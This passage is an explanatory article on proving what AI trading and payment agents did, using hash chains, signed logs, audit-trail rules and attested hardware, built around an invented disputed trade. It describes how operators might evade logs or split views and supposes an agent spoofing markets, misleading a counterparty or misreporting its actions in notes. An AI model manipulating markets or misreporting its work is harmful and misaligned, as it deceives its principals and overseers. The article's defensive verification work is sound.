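# Verifying AI agents that trade, pay and negotiate: what can be proved about their actions and what cannot

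## What has to be checked when an AI agent trades, pays or negotiates?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads inputs, decides what to do and acts by calling tools such as a wallet, an exchange or a payment card. In 2026 people and firms use agents to trade shares and digital tokens, pay for goods and services, and bargain over prices. Verifying an agent means establishing afterwards what it did, and how it came to do it, without relying on the word of whoever ran it. An exchange's own records will normally show whether a sale took place. Showing that the agent's software ran unaltered is harder, and showing why the agent traded is harder still.

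### The parties and the agent's loop

The principal is the person or firm whose money or interests the agent handles, and the principal's stated limits and instructions form the agent's mandate. The operator runs the machine and the code on which the agent depends (some papers call it the "host"). The counterparty is on the other side of the deal. A verifier is anyone who checks a claim about the agent without trusting the operator. This is often the principal or the counterparty, and sometimes an auditor, a court or a regulator. The same person can have more than one role. Someone who runs their own trading agent on a home computer is both principal and operator, so they don't have to trust a separate operator, but a regulator may still want to check what the agent did.

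The agent works in a loop. Its program assembles an input, which might include the mandate, the account balance, recent prices and stored notes, and sends it to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The model returns text that may include a tool call, such as an order to buy 400 units at $100. The program passes the call to the tool, which for a trade signs the order with the account's key and sends it to the exchange. The exchange's reply goes into the next input, and the loop starts again. The full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results is the agent's execution trace.

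Whoever controls the machine can interfere at any of these points. An operator could insert a sentence into the input, substitute a cheaper model, discard an answer and ask again, or write an order by hand and log it as the agent's. Bad trades can also happen when the operator is honest. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which agents hire and pay one another. Its threat model allows for honest agents that follow every rule and still decide badly, because a counterparty's wording swayed them or because several agents share a model and its errors.

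### What agents already do with money

Brokerages have gone furthest. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let customers connect outside agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other services. These agents can read balances, positions and order history and buy or sell shares on their own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In late September Robinhood began offering a simpler agent hosted in its own app to all its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A customer can ask it to buy $200 of one stock, or to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

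Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents by then, and Robinhood reported nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 per account, so the figure probably counts more than completed trades. Agent accounts held over $250 million by late October, still a small share of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to 金融界's Chinese-language transcript of the company's earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

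Card networks report less agent activity. Visa's chief executive told analysts in October that agent purchases remained "very small" beside the rest of the business, and the company did not disclose how many of its 281 billion yearly transactions came from agents (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of online commerce by number of transactions and 0.2% by value. In November Visa opened a programme in which more than 140 merchants and payment firms test agent-initiated payments.

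Agents can also pay each other directly. Under x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, a web server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays in stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency), then repeats the request. The latest figures in *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which run to 1 September 2026, show 432,913 such payments on the blockchain Base. They total $130,171, with a median of $0.0012. Monthly traffic peaked at 240,098 payments in March and had fallen to 1,098 by August. The count covers one payment route on one blockchain, so it is a lower bound.

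About four fifths of that money moved on 4 December 2025, when someone sent $9,997 through a cascade of accounts that halved the sum at each step. At least 42% of the day's volume was the same dollars being sent on again. The blockchain proves that every one of those payments took place, but the total greatly overstates real commerce.

It is less clear what happens when an agent's trade goes wrong. According to The Decoder, Robinhood holds customers responsible for every trade, including those the agent makes without asking, and warns that agents' strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable. In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with the agent's actions, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. This is useful, but the customer has to trust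 the firm's own records, and the firm also operates the agent inside its app.

### One disputed trade

The following sections use an invented example. A cooperative keeps part of its treasury in a token that trades on an exchange, and an agent manages that treasury on an operator's machine. The agent's mandate lets it sell at most 50 units a day, for at least $100 each, and spend at most $50,000 a day on purchases. One day the agent places an order to buy 400 units at $100 each, then cancels it before anyone fills it. Minutes later it sells 40 units at $101 each.

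None of this breaks the stated limits. The buy order would have cost $40,000 if it had gone through, and the sale was under the daily cap and above the minimum price. But the cooperative never wanted 400 more units, and it suspects the operator of interfering, perhaps to raise the price while selling its own tokens. A regulator suspects spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. Other traders could see an order to buy 400 units, ten times the size of the later sale. If that order pushed the price up, the cooperative gained $40 for every dollar the price rose.

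The orders may also have an innocent explanation. Dealers routinely offer to buy at $100 and sell at $101, and they cancel orders constantly as prices move. The agent may have read something between the two orders that changed its assessment, or it may have made a mistake. When Visa (2026) ran 22 models through 15 shopping tasks, 42.8% of the runs failed, and 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. That rate doesn't carry over to managing a treasury, which is a different job from shopping for a television, but an odd order from an agent is only weak evidence of a scheme.

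The two suspicions also conflict. If the operator typed the buy order, the regulator will ask what the operator intended. If the operator can prove that it never interfered with the agent, it clears itself, and the cooperative has to explain what its own agent was doing.

People could make at least these claims about the trade:

1. The sale took place: 40 units changed hands at $101, after a buy order for 400 units had come and gone.
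2. The key assigned to the agent signed the buy order, the cancellation and the sale.
3. The audit trail (the time-ordered record of inputs, decisions and actions) is whole, with nothing missing, added or moved.
4. The program that ran was the one the cooperative had approved.
5. The named model, given the recorded input, produced the recorded decisions.
6. The prices, balances and messages that the agent read were genuine.
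7. Nobody steered the agent, whether by a hidden instruction or by discarding answers until a convenient one came up.
8. The agent stayed within its mandate.
9. Whatever the agent told the buyer was true, for instance that it held 40 units and had authority to sell them.
10. The reasons in the agent's trace are the reasons for which it acted.
11. The agent tends to manipulate: in similar markets it would again place and cancel large orders when that pays.
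12. The agent, or someone behind it, placed the buy order to mislead other traders.

Each later section takes up one of these claims, or a few that stand or fall together, in this order.

The claims get harder to prove as the list goes on, and some depend on others. For example, checking the daily cap requires a complete record of the day's sales. A receipt for the sale of 40 units shows that this sale was within the cap, but a second sale of 20 units that day would have broken the mandate. Checking the cap doesn't require knowing which program or model made the sales.

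In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe automated decisions as a chain in which a person's intent becomes a program and the program turns an input into an output. Trust can fail at every link. Cryptography and special hardware can certify that the output came from running the program on the input, which Allen and colleagues call "computational integrity". They use "data integrity" for the assurance that a program fetched its data correctly from a particular website. A price feed can pass that test and still be wrong, because the certificate covers only where the number came from. A certificate about the computation also doesn't show whether the program faithfully expressed what the cooperative wanted when it wrote its mandate.

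### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A toy hash could write the order "sell 40 at 101" as the number 40101, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder, 40. If someone changes the order to "sell 41 at 101", the remainder becomes 70, so anyone who recorded the original fingerprint can detect the change. But a forger could change the order to "sell 40 at 198", which also leaves 40. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

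A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. For example, the public key could be the numbers 7 and 143, and the private key the number 103. To sign the fingerprint 40, the signer raises it to the power 103, divides by 143 and keeps the remainder, which is 79. Anyone can check the signature by raising 79 to the power 7 and dividing by 143, which leaves a remainder of 40. The signature therefore fits that order and would not fit the altered one. A forger would need the private number, and could work it out by factoring 143 into 11 × 13. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can do this in any useful time.

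What a signature establishes is that somebody used the key. If the cooperative's operator holds a copy, its signatures look exactly like the agent's.

A commitment lets someone fix a piece of data now and reveal it later. Suppose the cooperative wants to keep its minimum price secret until after a trade, then show that it had been $100 from the start. It joins the words "minimum 100" to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. After the trade it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The cooperative cannot switch to "minimum 95", because it could not find another text with the same hash. Without the random number, a buyer could discover the price early by hashing "minimum 99", "minimum 100" and so on until one matched. An operator can commit to its audit trail in the same way, minute by minute, so that it cannot rewrite the trail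 once a dispute begins, though the original entries could still be false.

### What "proof" means here

A proof here is evidence a verifier can check by a fixed procedure. The procedure is sound if a false statement passes with at most some small, stated probability, and complete if an honest party with a true statement can get it accepted. A useful procedure needs both properties, since it could be complete just by accepting every statement, or sound just by rejecting every one.

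Suppose an operator has altered one of the 1,000 entries in an audit trail. A verifier who compares 100 random entries with the exchange's own copies will miss the alteration nine times in ten. This check is complete, because an honest trail always passes, but it is hardly sound, because the altered trail usually passes too. If the operator had published a hash of the whole trail before the dispute, the verifier could hash all 1,000 entries and compare the two hashes. The verifier would then detect any alteration made after publication, unless the operator had broken the hash function.

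For agents that work for hire, Sun and colleagues include cost and time in these definitions. A receipt for work is sound if there is a stated bound on either the chance of accepting bad work or the cost of forcing it through. It is complete if an honest provider whose work is good can get it accepted within the task's deadline and budget. They assessed 12 systems and standards for transacting agents. None fully supported soundness; seven supported it under extra conditions and five did not support it at all. Four supported completeness conditionally, four did not support it, and the question did not apply to the other four. The survey excludes closed platforms, so its results don't show how a broker such as Robinhood would score.

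Both properties rest on assumptions, and a dispute may be about those assumptions rather than the mathematics. Allen and colleagues write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a forger has only a negligible probability of faking a certificate of computation. Other assumptions concern people and equipment: that the private key never left the wallet, that the chip maker built the hardware as described, and that the exchange reports its own trades truthfully. If the key has leaked, the signature on the 400-unit order is still valid, but we can no longer conclude from it that the agent placed the order.

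Proving each step separately may also not be enough to verify the whole transaction. Sun and colleagues give the example of an escrow, an account that holds a payment until an evaluator approves the work. The registry identifies the provider correctly, the evaluator has the authority to approve, and the escrow pays out exactly as written, but the customer still gets bad work because nobody tied the approval to evidence about quality. Similarly, each of the three actions in the cooperative's trade can carry a valid signature and stay within every limit, and the sequence may still be spoofing.

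### Proof, prevention and cost

An alternative to proving that a violation did not happen is to make it impossible. If the cooperative's wallet rejects any sale beyond 50 units a day, nobody needs to trust the agent to respect that limit, although somebody still has to check that the wallet enforces it and that no other key can move the tokens. Robinhood's separate account similarly limits an agent's losses to what the customer has moved into it. Prevention works only if a machine can apply the rule at the moment of action. It would not have helped with the 400-unit order, because the order was within the spending limit and a ban on cancelling orders would rule out much honest trading.

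The remaining approach is to make violations expensive. An operator might put down a $5,000 deposit that it forfeits if caught tampering. If tampering would earn it $2,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected loss is only $1,000, so tampering is profitable. It stops being profitable if the chance rises to one in two, because the expected loss is then $2,500. The same reasoning applies to identity. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 entries in a public registry of agents that anyone may join, and they observe that an entry means little if it costs little to create.

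A deposit like this doesn't prove anything about a particular trade, and it deters an operator only if the operator expects that others can show what happened. To claim the $5,000, the cooperative would need evidence of tampering that convinces whoever holds the money, and most of that evidence would have to come from records on the operator's own machine.

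## What does a record of an agent's actions prove, and what can be missing from it?

The easiest claim to prove about the cooperative's trade is that 40 units changed hands at $101. If the exchange settles trades on a public blockchain, anyone can look up the transfer. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature and the balance before they accept an entry. The entry therefore shows which accounts exchanged what, where the transfer came in the sequence, and that someone used the selling account's private key.

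A signature doesn't show who used the key, since anyone with a copy of the key can produce the same signature. The cooperative can narrow the possibilities by giving the agent a key that no person uses, but it then has to show that nobody copied it. Some exchanges authenticate orders with a code made from a secret that the customer and the exchange share. The exchange can rely on this code to check an order, but the code is weak evidence in court because either side could have produced it.

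The settlement entry also leaves out the 400-unit buy order that started the dispute. That order moved no tokens or money, so the ledger shows only 40 units going out and $4,040 coming in. A few blockchain exchanges write every order and cancellation to the chain, and there the ledger would be enough to show the order. On other exchanges, the order appears only in the order book, the list of open offers to buy and sell.

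American regulators know this problem from the stock market. The older "electronic blue sheet" system, through which brokers answer requests for trading data, covers only executed trades, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). To investigate spoofing, regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that records each order from its origin to its execution or cancellation.

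An honest exchange that keeps records of cancelled orders can establish what happened on the market, but it has no record of what the agent read or what the model answered. Those details are in the audit trail kept by the operator, who is one of the suspects.

### Making changes to a log visible

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. The toy hash from the previous section divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The order to buy 400 units at $100 becomes 400100, which leaves a remainder of 72. Its cancellation becomes 400000, and putting 72 in front gives 72400000, which leaves 73. The sale becomes 40101, and putting 73 in front gives 7340101, which leaves 14. The operator gives the 14 to the cooperative at the end of the day.

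Suppose the operator later changes the first entry to an order for 40 units. The three hashes become 39, 55 and 43, and the last no longer matches the cooperative's 14. If the operator instead deletes the buy order and its cancellation, only the sale remains and the final hash is 40. The cooperative can detect edits, deletions and reordering only because it holds the original final hash. If nobody outside held that hash, the operator could quickly recompute the whole chain to hide the changes.

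To check one entry against a chain, a verifier needs the hashes of all the entries after it. With a Merkle tree, the verifier needs far fewer hashes. Suppose the day's log has eight entries: the agent reads its balance, reads the prices, places the buy order, receives the exchange's acknowledgement, cancels, receives confirmation, sells 40 units, and receives the report of the sale. The bottom row of the tree below shows a toy hash for each entry. Each number higher up is the remainder when the two numbers beneath it are written side by side as one number and divided by 97.

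```
                   17
           71              95
       06      53      35      87
     15  58  72  31  69  22  40  64
```

The cooperative holds only the top number, the root. To prove that the buy order is in the log, the operator hands over the order and the numbers 31, 06 and 95. The verifier then works upwards:

1. The order, 400100, leaves 72.
2. 72 and 31 make 7231, which leaves 53.
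3. 06 and 53 make 0653, which leaves 71.
4. 71 and 95 make 7195, which leaves 17, the root.

If the operator presented an order for 40 units instead, the same steps would give 39, 51, 69 and 11, and the check would fail. The proof needs three hashes for eight entries and 20 for a million, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. It keeps the other entries private, provided that each contains a random number to prevent guessing. A similar short proof shows that today's tree extends yesterday's without changing it. The tree stops the same attacks as the chain, but a counterparty who cares about a single entry can check it with less work.

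With either structure, an operator can still wait for a complaint, write a clean log and pretend that it dates from the day of the trade. An outside timestamp prevents this. The operator either sends each root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time, or includes it in a blockchain transaction. This proves that the log existed by that time, but not that its entries are true. The operator can also still rewrite any entries made since the last stamp. If the sale took place at 10:09 and the next stamp came at 11:00, the operator had 51 minutes to change the record of the sale.

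An operator can also keep two logs, a trick known as a split view. The cooperative gets a chain without the buy order, ending in 40, and the regulator gets the full one, ending in 14. Both logs are consistent and can carry genuine timestamps. The two recipients will notice only if they compare their final hashes. If the operator signed both as the log for the same day, the two signatures together prove that it cheated.

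Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes an agent log in which witnesses countersign each root, and one registry already runs such a log. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept a root only if four have signed it. An honest witness signs a root only if it extends the last one that witness signed. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. A split view therefore fails if no more than two witnesses are dishonest.

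### Events that nobody logged

Hashes, timestamps and witnesses protect an entry once it exists. If the operator types a buy order by hand and never logs it, every hash still matches, the timestamps are valid and all the witnesses hold the same copy of the log. A verifier can use the log and a published hash to check that the entries haven't been altered since the hash was published. To check that no events are missing, the verifier has to compare the log with a second source of information about what happened.

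The easiest way to expose deleted entries is to number them. If entry 4 is missing between 3 and 5, somebody removed it. But an event that never received a number leaves no gap, and a log that stops at entry 6 looks complete even if the operator is hiding 7 and 8. The operator can make missing entries at the end detectable by committing to an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. Numbers assigned by the other side are stronger evidence. If the exchange numbers its messages to the account consecutively, the operator cannot renumber them to hide one.

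Counterparties can also sign receipts. The buyer of the 40 units could confirm the sale, and the exchange could confirm each order it received. But the verifier has to know whom to ask, and a counterparty may side with the operator. The cancelled buy order had no seller, so only the exchange could have issued a receipt for it.

The cooperative's most useful check is to compare the log with the exchange's records, looking in each for orders missing from the other. This would immediately expose a buy order hidden from the log, and an order that appears only in the log is probably invented. The check cannot reveal events that never reached the exchange, such as a message the agent read or a model answer the operator threw away, or orders from an account that nobody disclosed.

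Finally, the operator can send each entry to an outside custodian as the agent works. The operator then cannot delete or alter that entry, even in the minutes before the entry is timestamped. But the custodian can hold only what the operator sends.

### A draft standard for agents' records

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) combines several of these remedies. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF design for keeping signed statements in logs that allow additions but no changes. Under the draft, the operator records every "material action" by an agent. Each record includes hashes of the agent's input and output, a list of its tool calls, timestamps, and identifiers for the agent and the operator. The operator signs the record and sends it to an independent custodian, which checks it and returns a signed receipt.

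The records form a hash chain:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent identifier)

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. A verifier checks that the content matches its hash, the chain hash is correct, the operator's signature is valid, and the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's. None of these checks requires the operator's cooperation.

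Part of the cooperative's trade could still be missing from the log. The draft lists eight types of action, including "trade_execution", but not placing or cancelling an order. Its general definition covers anything that initiates a transfer of value, and Emirdag recommends recording any action whose effects outsiders can observe, so a careful operator would log all three steps. A less careful operator could argue that the buy order transferred nothing and was easy to undo. Its log would then contain only the sale and still pass all four checks.

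Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbering is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures events. This is true if the record was numbered before it was suppressed, but if the software drops the event earlier, the next event takes the number and no gap appears. In one of the two designs the draft allows, the custodian assigns numbers as records arrive, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap. Each agent identifier also has its own chain, and the operator assigns the identifiers. The operator could therefore run a second agent with its own chain, and the first chain need not refer to it.

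The draft also sets no limit on the delay between an action and its capture by the operator's software, though the software must submit the action within five minutes of capturing it. The times of the action and the capture both come from the operator's side. A long delay would be visible in the record and a reason to ask questions.

The draft requires a hash of the agent's raw input and makes a hash of its reasoning optional. A verifier can use a hash to confirm a copy of the data that someone produces later, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. The hashes may therefore be of little use if the operator has deleted the data.

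Emirdag states that the guarantees are void if the same entity is both operator and custodian. Even if they are separate, the paper says, the two could collude to fabricate or suppress records without detection by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. Outside witnesses would make it harder to alter the chain later, but they could not supply a record that neither party had submitted. Making a record takes little computation, but each one needs the hash of the one before, so an agent's records must be made one at a time. If the custodian assigns the numbers, the software must also wait for the custodian's reply before finishing the next record.

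The draft is a proposal by one author, Emirdag of VERIDIC Inc., a company that also publishes the record format the draft builds on. In July 2026, the IETF's page listed the draft as an individual submission, outside any of the streams through which the IETF publishes standards. It was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

Several related drafts appeared in the same year. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) covers records of an agent's actions, including those that were blocked. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) covers signed decisions to allow, deny or challenge an action before the program sends it. The cooperative could check these permits against the action records. If it found a permit for the 400-unit order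 but no record of the order, it would know to look for one. But if an operator bypassed both systems, there would be no permit or action record to compare.

### What securities rules already require

Stock markets partly solve the problem of incomplete records by making several parties report the same order. Rule 613, the US regulation behind the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), requires exchanges and brokers to report each order's origin, routing, changes, cancellation and execution. A cancellation report must include the time and an identifier for whoever gave the instruction. Brokers and exchanges must send most of this data by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day. If a broker hides an order it sent to an exchange, the exchange's report will still show it.

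These duties apply to shares and listed options. They cover an order for listed shares from an agent account at a broker such as Robinhood, but probably not an order for the cooperative's token, unless the token is a security of a kind that the CAT covers.

Even this record is allowed some errors. Rule 613 requires a maximum error rate, and the central database must measure the actual rate every business day. The rule also requires timestamps at least to the millisecond, but the clocks may be off by more than that. *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), a rule of the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires a broker's clock to stay within 50 milliseconds of the atomic clock at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or within one second if it is used only for manual orders. The broker must keep its synchronisation logs for five years. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2020-02*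 (2025) gives a limit of 100 microseconds for exchanges.

Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by a tenth of a second, so if two events happen closer together than that, the records may show them in the wrong order. This matters little for the cooperative, whose buy order and sale were minutes apart, but it could matter in a dispute about which of two automated traders reacted to the other.

Rule 613's list of required details does not include the algorithm or model that chose the trade, but the list is a minimum, and separate technical specifications tell firms exactly what to report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016), a technical standard that accompanies the MiFID II rules on financial markets, explicitly requires trading venues to record the "person or computer algorithm" responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible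 for executing it. Venues must also give every event a sequence number and note whether an order was part of a market-making strategy, in which a dealer continually offers both to buy and to sell. The note about market-making would be relevant to the innocent explanation of the cooperative's orders.

The algorithm field covers only people and algorithms inside the firm that is a member of the venue, and it stays blank if the decision was made elsewhere. If the cooperative's agent sent its order through a broker, the record would identify the cooperative as the client but might not mention the agent. A firm that fills in the field gives a code of up to 50 characters. A regulator can use the code to group orders from the same algorithm, but the code is the firm's own statement and doesn't prove which program ran.

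Recent changes in the US have mostly reduced what the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) keeps. The system handled 154 trillion events in 2024, and its initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, compared with the $55.8 million a year the SEC estimated in 2016. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to collect customers' names and addresses. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

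In March the SEC (2026) let the exchanges delete Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) data after three years instead of the five that Rule 613 had required. It also let them stop reporting messages they reject. An agent's failed attempts to trade may now be harder to find in that record.

On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed replacing Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26 and taking direct control of the database. Firms would report substantially the same information and would have to keep their own records of it for at least three years, as described in National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The present duties continue in the meantime. In the EU, the securities regulator ESMA proposed no changes to the order-record standard in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), because it preferred a wider review of overlapping reporting rules.

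### The agent's own account

The cooperative could also ask the agent what happened. The model would write a new answer after the event, based on whatever input the program supplied. If that input left out the day's trace, the model would have no record of its actions to draw on, but it might still produce a plausible story. Even with the trace, it could misread or misdescribe what it had done. Its answer is testimony, like a trader's recollection, which may be true and may point investigators to something they can check. Hashing and timestamping the answer would prove only that the agent gave it.

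The same goes for notes that the agent writes while it works. Suppose the model writes "buy order cancelled" when the exchange has rejected the cancellation. The note enters the log with a valid hash while the order remains open. The exchange's reply would reveal the mistake if the program had saved that reply. An audit trail should therefore record tool calls and replies as they happen, outside the model's control, and keep them separate from the model's descriptions of them. A later section covers further questions about reasoning that the model wrote before the trade.

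Emirdag's draft doesn't specify how to capture the agent's actions. One option is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that copies everything passing through it. The proxy will miss any call that takes another route, so the wallet should accept orders only from the proxy. In the cooperative's case, the operator runs both the agent and the proxy, and could modify the proxy to leave out the buy order before anything was hashed or signed.

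## Can it be shown which program ran?

The cooperative approved a specific program to manage its treasury. If the operator ran an altered version, the audit trail is in doubt, because the altered program could have written every entry. Publishing the approved program's hash doesn't prove which program ran, because the operator could keep the approved file on disk, where it would match the hash, and run a different one.

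A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide better evidence of which program ran. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The machine's operator can start the program, stop it or cut off its network connection, but cannot read or change its memory while it runs. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can use existing software with few changes.

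The chip can also produce evidence of which program is inside the TEE. This process, called remote attestation, lets someone on another computer check the program without trusting the operator.

### How remote attestation works

When a TEE starts, the hardware hashes the code that it loads. This hash is the measurement. The chip also holds a private signing key, and its manufacturer publishes certificates that vouch for the matching public key. The cooperative could then check the operator's machine as follows:

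1. The cooperative sends the machine a new random number, or nonce.
2. The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce. The signed statement is the attestation.
3. The cooperative checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer, and makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
4. It compares the measurement with the hash of the program it approved.
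5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent.

If the last three steps succeed, the verifier has evidence that the remote machine launched the approved software in a genuine TEE, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Suppose the approved program's measurement is 58 and the nonce is 23. Written side by side, they make 5823, which the toy hash from the first section turns into 3. If the chip held the toy private key from that section, its signature would be 16. The cooperative raises 16 to the power 7, divides by 143 and gets a remainder of 3, so the signature fits. An altered program with the measurement 61 would produce a hash of 12. The operator couldn't reuse yesterday's attestation, which was made for the nonce 51, because its signature fits a hash of 31 rather than 3.

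The measurement describes the program as it was when loaded, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. The operator also has to set this up before the trade. If the agent ran on an ordinary machine that day, no later attestation can show which program placed the 400-unit order.

### Tying the wallet key to the program

An attestation shows that the approved program was running, but the operator could run it in a TEE and still make the trades from a laptop. To connect the program to the trade, the cooperative needs a wallet key that exists only inside the TEE.

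*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses such a key in a system that issues certified statements about private data. When the system's program starts, it creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the attestation's nonce field, so the chip's signature covers both the program's measurement and the public key. The field can also hold a single hash of a key and a fresh nonce, as in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to services that relay requests to language models.

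The same method would work for a wallet. The cooperative would obtain the attestation and check the program before moving tokens into the account that belongs to the attested public key. When the 400-unit order appeared, anyone could check its signature against that key. If the private key had never left the TEE, the order, the cancellation and the sale must all have come from the approved program. The cooperative could no longer plausibly argue that the operator had typed the buy order by hand. The operator could still have secretly added a sentence to the agent's input, which a later section covers.

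If a copy of the private key exists outside the program, all these checks still pass, but they no longer show where the order came from. The cooperative therefore has to confirm from the source code that the program creates the key itself, never exports it, and signs only the orders that its own loop produces. If the program signed anything the operator sent, the operator could trade with the key even though it remained secret.

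Copies of the key can easily arise for practical reasons. An exchange that authenticates orders with a shared secret always has a copy. The operator may also want a backup, because if the only key were on a machine that broke, the treasury could be lost. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a wallet contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the money and accepts a transaction only with a valid attestation or from a listed TEE key. If the cooperative controlled the list, it could replace a lost key without anyone having kept a copy.

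Few developers seem to use such programmable accounts. Shen and colleagues found references to the relevant Ethereum standards in only two of 560 code repositories, and concluded that agents overwhelmingly still transact from bare keys or from their operator's wallet. They didn't count how many of those keys were inside TEEs.

### From a measurement to source code

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which code produces it. The measurement covers the binary file that the machine runs, which a compiler makes from source code. The cooperative could read the published source and find nothing wrong while the operator ran a binary compiled from different source code.

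A reproducible build solves this problem. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary, so the cooperative can compile the program itself and compare the measurements. Many ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as the compiler inserting the date.

The prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues did not have a reproducible build. They used a record from Google's build service to link the binary to its source, so verifiers have to trust Google's build system. The prototype also ran on Google's cloud, where verifiers don't receive Intel's own attestation and have to rely instead on a token, signed by Google, that contains the measurements.

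*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an alternative that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. A builder program runs inside a TEE, compiles the source, and issues an attestation that contains the hash of the source and the measurement of the resulting binary. This works for ordinary builds that nobody can reproduce exactly, and the source can stay secret. But the builder must be open to inspection, because a malicious compiler inside it could add a backdoor and still produce a valid attestation.

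*The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", so somebody still has to read the source code that ran to judge whether it is harmless.

### Who can change the program

Every update changes the measurement. The cooperative has to know who can authorise a new version and how that version gets access to the wallet key. If the old program passes the key to any version the operator has signed, the operator can write a version that makes whatever trades the operator wants. The signature on an order would then show only that the order came from some program the operator had approved.

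Suppose version 1 passes the key to version 2 at 9:00, version 2 places the buy order at 10:00, and version 1 has the key again by noon. If the cooperative asks for an attestation at noon, it gets the right measurement and the same public key, and the signature on the order is valid, even though version 2 placed it. To prevent this, each version could create its own key, which the cooperative would add to the wallet's list after checking the code, or the program could pass its key only to versions whose hashes the cooperative has signed. Both methods slow urgent repairs, because the operator has to wait for the cooperative to approve the new version.

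If version 1 has a bug that exposes the key, the cooperative should remove that version from the list. Otherwise, the operator could go back to it. The same applies to old versions of the chip's built-in software. Breckenridge and colleagues require verifiers to reject any platform that is below a minimum version or has a feature with known risks switched on.

### What the program loads after it starts

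An agent's program may do little more than load a prompt (the standing instructions for the model), the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and the agent's memory, and then run the loop. These three inputs determine most of what the agent does, but the program's measurement is the same whatever they contain. In the toy example, the measurement would be 58 whether the prompt told the agent to keep the treasury balanced or to push up the price before selling.

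The loader can refuse any file whose hash isn't on a list fixed in its code. The measurement then covers the files too, but even a small correction to the prompt requires a new version of the program.

Imamura describes more flexible methods. In one, the host supplies a policy that lists the permitted software, and the attestation includes the policy's hash. A component inside the TEE checks the policy against this hash before launching anything. In another, the operating system inside the TEE logs the hash of each file it opens. It also updates a register that can only accumulate entries, so nobody can rewrite the log undetected. The verifier compares each file name and hash with a list of acceptable ones. An open-source server can also hash the model weights as it loads them and include the result in the evidence. The verifier can rely on that hash because it has already checked the server's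 code.

These methods work well for prompts and weights, which have known correct hashes. Memory is harder because it changes with every trade, so there is no approved version to compare it with. The program can record a hash of each new version in the audit trail, so that an investigator can later check a copy against it. But the memory file is probably on the operator's disk, so the operator could restart the agent on Thursday with its memory from Tuesday, which is genuine but out of date. To detect this, the program needs to check the file against a record that the operator can't roll back, such as a log kept by an outside custodian.

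A verifier that measures only the application can also miss changes to shared software libraries installed on the machine, so it needs a separate measurement of the surrounding system. If one agent depends on others, the verifier needs to know about them too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design called the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity.

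Prices and messages that arrive over the network need different evidence, including the TEE programs for fetching web data that a later section covers.

### Programs that outsiders may not read

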